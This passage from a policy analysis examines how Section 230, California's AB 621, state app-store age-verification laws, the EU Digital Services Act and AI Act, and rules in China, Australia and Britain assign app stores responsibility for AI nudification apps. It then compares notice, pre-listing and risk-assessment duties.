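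The plaintiffs reply that they are suing the companies as sellers, not as publishers. EPIC's *In re*, a summary by a privacy group that supports the plaintiffs, argues that Section 230 blocks a claim only if the claim would both require the company to monitor and remove other people's content and base that duty on the company's role as a publisher.

Apple's argument about monitoring is stronger for AI apps than for casino games. A reviewer can recognise a slot machine by opening the game. In an AI photo editor, a customer may spend the same credits on a retouched holiday picture or a fake nude, so Apple can't tell which from the payment and would have to test the app. The argument is weaker once someone has sent Apple the app's name and a reproducible result, because Apple no longer has to search for the problem.

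The latest briefs listed in the appeal date from July 2026. A ruling from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court hearing the case, would bind federal courts in California and eight other western states.

Advertising currently seems better protected from liability than payments. Meta (2026) summarises Davila's ruling as barring liability for "hosting and promoting" the games. On that reasoning, Apple could be protected when it sells the top search result to a nudification app, but not when a customer who follows the advertisement buys a subscription. The distinction may exist because selling advertising space is a traditional part of publishing, but the store profits from the prohibited app in both cases.

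Section 230 may protect a platform less when the platform supplies the AI model. The law covers information from *another* provider. When Roblox's own model writes a game character's reply, Roblox can't easily claim that the words came entirely from someone else. The creator's hidden instructions and the player's question also shape the reply, and courts haven't settled how much that matters.

### San Francisco's letters

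On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sent cease-and-desist letters to Apple about eight apps and to Google about five. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify apps* (2026) reports that developers advertised most of the apps as face-swap tools. Chiu accused both companies of "aiding and abetting" sales of illegal sexual deepfakes, because they offer the apps, collect customers' payments and keep a share of the money. He demanded that the stores remove the apps, stop processing payments for their developers and run recurring reviews to catch replacements. He gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply.

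The letters appear to rest on Assembly Bill 621, which California enacted in October 2025. It applies to anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the making or sharing of such images, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Legislature explains in another analysis that many operators are anonymous or offshore, so the bill also covers the companies that host them, process their payments or promote them. According to LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, courts can presume that a service provider is culpable if it fails to act on evidence that it is enabling deepfake pornography. A detailed letter from a prosecutor may therefore increase a store's legal risk, because the store can no longer say that it didn't know.

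An app's developer could still argue that a general face-swap tool isn't a deepfake pornography service. The law's wording fits an app built to undress people better than it fits a popular editor that can also do it.

The size of the penalty is uncertain. TechSpot reports at least $25,000 per violation, while Malwarebytes reports up to $25,000. At $25,000 per violation, the total would be $325,000 if each of the 13 apps counted as one violation, a negligible amount for either company. If each sale counted instead, 10,000 sales would bring the total to $250 million. According to LegiPlex, people shown in the images can also claim up to $50,000, or $250,000 if the defendant acted maliciously.

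Google said it removed all five apps. Apple removed three of its eight, began closing their developers' accounts, and told four other developers to fix violations or face removal. Its response to the remaining app is unexplained. Apple's removal rate was 38%, down from 83% after the Tech Transparency Project's April report, which carried no legal threat. Google's rose from 35% to 100%. With so few apps, these differences could easily reflect which apps Chiu chose.

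Malwarebytes describes the focus on payments as an attempt to get around Section 230. A California statute can't override that federal law, so the city's case depends heavily on what the Ninth Circuit decides about casino chips.

In a letter on 19 May 2026, a coalition of 55 civil society groups led by UltraViolet Action asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over nudification apps, according to EPIC (2026), which also signed. The letter places no duty on the stores. Sherman, who works for UltraViolet, says the organisation followed it with a letter from more than 12,000 people. Sherman also describes recent deepfake lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon, but these are against SpaceX over Grok, not against either store.

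An attorney general could avoid part of the Section 230 problem by suing over a store's own promises. If a store advertises that it keeps nudification apps out, that statement is the store's speech, not the developer's. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit allowed a similar claim to proceed against the makers of an anonymous messaging app, who had promised to unmask bullies. The attorney general would have to show that the store's promise was specific enough to be false, and a phrase like "a safe and trusted place" might be too vague.

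Federal law addresses non-consensual intimate images more directly than the apps that make them. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required services that mainly carry users' content to remove these images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. The Act helps a victim whose picture is on a social network, but it probably doesn't require an app store to remove the app that made the picture.

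### Age checks in Texas and other states

Texas's *App Store Accountability Act* requires an app store to place each new account holder in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The store must link a minor's account to a parent's, get the parent's consent for every download and purchase, and display each app's age rating. A violation is a deceptive trade practice, for which Texas law allows civil penalties of up to $10,000.

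Several states have passed similar laws:

| State | What the store must do | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Verify age, get parental consent, display ratings | Attorney general | In force since 28 May 2026, during an appeal |
| Alabama | Verify age, get parental consent | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California | Pass on an age signal from device set-up | Attorney general | Starts in January 2027 |
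| Utah | Verify age, get parental consent, including for many pre-installed apps | Private lawsuits, up to $1,000 per violation or actual damages if greater | Starts 6 May 2027 |
| Louisiana | Verify age, get parental consent | Attorney general | Starts 1 July 2027 |

*Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (Wiley Rein, 2026) is the source for the Texas, Louisiana and Alabama dates. After Utah removed its attorney general's power to enforce the law, the industry dropped its constitutional challenge in April (McDermott, *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed*). Damages in private suits could still reach $50 million if a store mishandled consent for 50,000 downloads by children and a court counted each one separately.

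California's law relies on the age a user enters when setting up a device, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Enacts Google-Backed Law for App Stores to Verify Age* (2025). *FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act* (2025) describes the law as a compromise that omits the parental consent rules found in Texas and Utah and puts more of the burden on developers.

None of these checks can correct a false rating. Suppose a 14-year-old in Texas asks to download an AI photo editor that can undress people and is rated 9+. The store correctly identifies her age group and shows her father the rating and the content that the developer says justifies it. The app looks harmless to him, so he approves the download, and the store has done everything the law requires. Dozens of apps in the October test with a 13-year-old's accounts would have been presented to a parent in the same way.

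Texas law requires developers to assign their apps' age ratings. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals read the law as letting stores rely on those ratings in good faith. A store breaks the rule on parental disclosures only if it *knowingly* misrepresents the information. Stores therefore have little reason to test an app before showing its rating to parents. They may have more reason to test it afterwards, since a store that keeps showing a 9+ rating after researchers have sent it proof that the app can be used for nudification can hardly claim good faith.

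The same court cited a brief describing children whom chatbots had encouraged to harm themselves, often in apps that stores presented as suitable for young teenagers. These cases are a good reason to want accurate age ratings, but the law still leaves rating to the developers who supplied the inaccurate ones.

Texas tries to deal with changes made after a parent approves an app. If a developer reports a significant change, such as one that affects the app's rating or materially alters how it works, the store must tell the parent and ask for consent again. But the developer's duty to report applies to changes in the terms of service or privacy policy, so a developer who switches to a less safe model without changing either document could argue that there was nothing to report.

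In December 2025 a district judge blocked the Texas law, comparing it to making bookstores check every customer's age and get a parent's consent before a teenager could buy a book (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED*). The Fifth Circuit let the law take effect while it considers the appeal, and on 6 July 2026 the Supreme Court declined to intervene (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). Neither order settles whether the law is constitutional.

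### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also protects platforms from liability for illegal material they host but don't know about, and forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. But a platform loses this protection if it learns of illegal material and doesn't act quickly. A notice counts as knowledge if it is precise enough for a diligent company to see the problem without a detailed legal analysis. A report that names an app and shows what it does can therefore have legal consequences for the platform in France that it might not have in Texas.

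Stores where businesses sell to consumers must also identify those businesses before listing their products. They must make reasonable efforts to randomly check listings against official databases of illegal products. The identity check should make disposable developer accounts harder to create. The random checks are less useful for embedded AI, because no official database of nudification apps seems to exist.

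The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These include Apple's App Store and Google Play, but not Steam. Each year, Apple and Google must assess the serious risks their stores create, such as the spread of illegal content, harm to children and gender-based violence. They must take reasonable measures against those risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it could have a critical effect on those risks.

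Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can fine the companies behind very large online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. For Apple, which had sales of about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, the maximum would be about $25 billion. Actual fines may be far smaller. The Commission's first DSA fine, imposed on X in December 2025 for matters unrelated to AI images, was €120 million.

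In October 2025 the Commission asked Apple and Google how they manage the risk that users, including children, will download harmful apps. It mentioned nudification apps and asked how the stores apply age ratings. Such a request is an early step and doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach. It went further with X in January 2026, opening a formal proceeding into whether the company had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service.

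In May 2026 the European Parliament and EU member states' governments also agreed to amend the AI Act to ban nudification systems themselves, with compliance required by 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against this. The AI Act's bans apply to companies that first put a system on the EU market and to those that use it. A store that passes on a developer's app may do neither, so the ban probably affects Apple and Google indirectly, by making it easier to show that a reported app is illegal.

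### China, Australia and Britain

Before listing an app, a store in China must have the developer state whether the app uses AI to generate content. If it does, the store must check the developer's materials on how the app labels that content. These duties come from labelling measures in force since 1 September 2025. The measures set no fines of their own, so officials punish violations under other laws.

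The Chinese labeling rule turns something like Valve's content survey into a legal duty, and it has the same weakness, because a developer can falsely answer no. It also addresses deception more than other harms. An app could correctly label a fake nude as AI-generated and pass this check, although other Chinese laws prohibit pornography.

In Australia, industry codes become binding once the online safety regulator, eSafety, registers them, and companies that break them risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A code for app stores that took effect in March 2026 covers age ratings and age checks for apps rated 18+. Here too, an app falsely rated 9+ would avoid the age check.

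eSafety can also order a store to stop offering an app within 24 hours if the app lets users post the worst illegal material and its provider has ignored an earlier removal notice. That power suits an app for sharing abuse images better than one for making them, since a user who saves a generated image to a phone hasn't posted anything.

Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't yet impose comparable duties on ordinary app stores. It requires the regulator, Ofcom, to report on children's use of app stores, and ministers may then add duties. The government's code of practice for app stores is voluntary and covers security and privacy. The Act does cover services where users encounter other users' content, such as Roblox. These services must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, the risk of harm to children.

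### Comparing the designs

A legislator who wants stores to control embedded AI can require them to act when notified of a problem, to check products before listing them, or to assess and report risk.

| Duty | Detection problem it eases | Problem it leaves | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on notice | The store doesn't have to find the app itself | Apps that nobody reports | Notices received, time to act, whether the app is gone |
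| Check before listing | Undeclared AI features and obviously missing safeguards | Rare failures, false answers and later changes | The developer's file and the store's records, usually private |
| Assess and report risk | Nobody measures what review misses | Which particular apps are harmful | Published assessments and audits |

A store can comply with a notice duty and still carry most of the apps the duty is meant to remove. If a store has 1,000 nudification apps, outsiders report 100 and the store removes 90, it has acted on 90% of the reports but still carries 910 of the apps. The duty works well where victims or investigators can identify an app, but badly when only the person who wanted the fake nudes knows about them. San Francisco's letters got at least eight of the 13 apps removed.

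A duty to check apps before listing them doesn't depend on someone witnessing a problem, but the law has to specify the check. China's measures concern labelling materials, so a store can comply without sending the app any prompts. If the law instead required stores to send one plain nudification request to every app that edits photos of people, they would catch most of the apps that have no safeguard. They would still miss apps that change their behaviour after approval, so the law would also have to require a repeat test. For chatbots, any affordable test would miss failures that occur once in several thousand replies.

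Risk assessment is the only one of these duties that could make a store measure how often it approves harmful apps. If a store tested a random sample of 300 approved AI photo apps and found that 30 produce fake nudes, it could report a failure rate of 10%, with a margin of error from roughly 7% to 14%, and a regulator could check whether that rate fell the next year. The DSA doesn't prescribe such a test, so Apple can keep using a weak measure such as the number of takedown notices. Independent auditors can challenge that measure, but the quality of the audit depends on the standard they apply.

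These duties could support each other. A risk assessment could identify photo editors as a frequent source of violations, the store could test every new one before listing it, and notices could alert it to some that changed later. In the United States, Section 230 would make a notice duty, and perhaps a testing duty, hard to impose, because both depend on the content of other companies' apps. A duty to publish a failure rate might be easier to impose under Section 230, though companies could challenge it as compelled speech.

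### Objections on speech, privacy and cost

The free-expression objection is strongest against laws that cover every app. Texas requires a parent's consent before a 17-year-old downloads a newspaper or a Bible app. *Amicus Brief to the Supreme Court of the United States* (2026), filed by the technology think tank ITIF and its allies, argues that app stores give people access to enormous amounts of fully protected speech. The brief disputes an order from the Fifth Circuit. That court had reasoned that Texas is regulating a transaction, in which even a "free" app takes the user's data as payment, and that selling protected works doesn't exempt a business from ordinary commercial rules.

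That reasoning works for terms of service and payments but is less convincing for reading the news. A law limited to nudification apps would restrict much less lawful speech. California Civil Liberties Advocacy still opposed AB 621 over free speech and platform liability, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A store that fears $25,000 penalties may remove lawful photo editors along with harmful ones. California reduces that risk by requiring knowledge or recklessness for liability, so an honest mistake isn't enough.

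Age checks also require stores to collect data about everyone, including adults. CCIA (2026), a trade group for technology companies, called Utah's system "burdensome and invasive" when it sued. Deseret News (2026) reports that Apple and Google had lobbied against the bill over the risks of recording users' ages. Texas partly addresses this objection by limiting what stores may collect, requiring encryption and making developers delete the age data after use. Those rules reduce the damage from a leak but can't prevent one. California relies on self-reported ages, which requires less data but allows children to enter a false birthday.

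Testing the apps intrudes on privacy much less than identifying their users does, because a store can test with AI-generated photos and customers don't have to reveal anything.

The Fifth Circuit called any burden from the Texas law minimal because stores need only "commercially reasonable" verification. That may be true of Apple and Google, but critics quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Developers Worry About Compliance With Texas App Store Law* say the law defines an app store broadly enough to cover sales of Kindle books and Xbox games. A small game store could struggle with the same rules. The EU largely avoids this problem by reserving its most expensive duties for the biggest platforms, so smaller stores have lighter obligations and receive less scrutiny.
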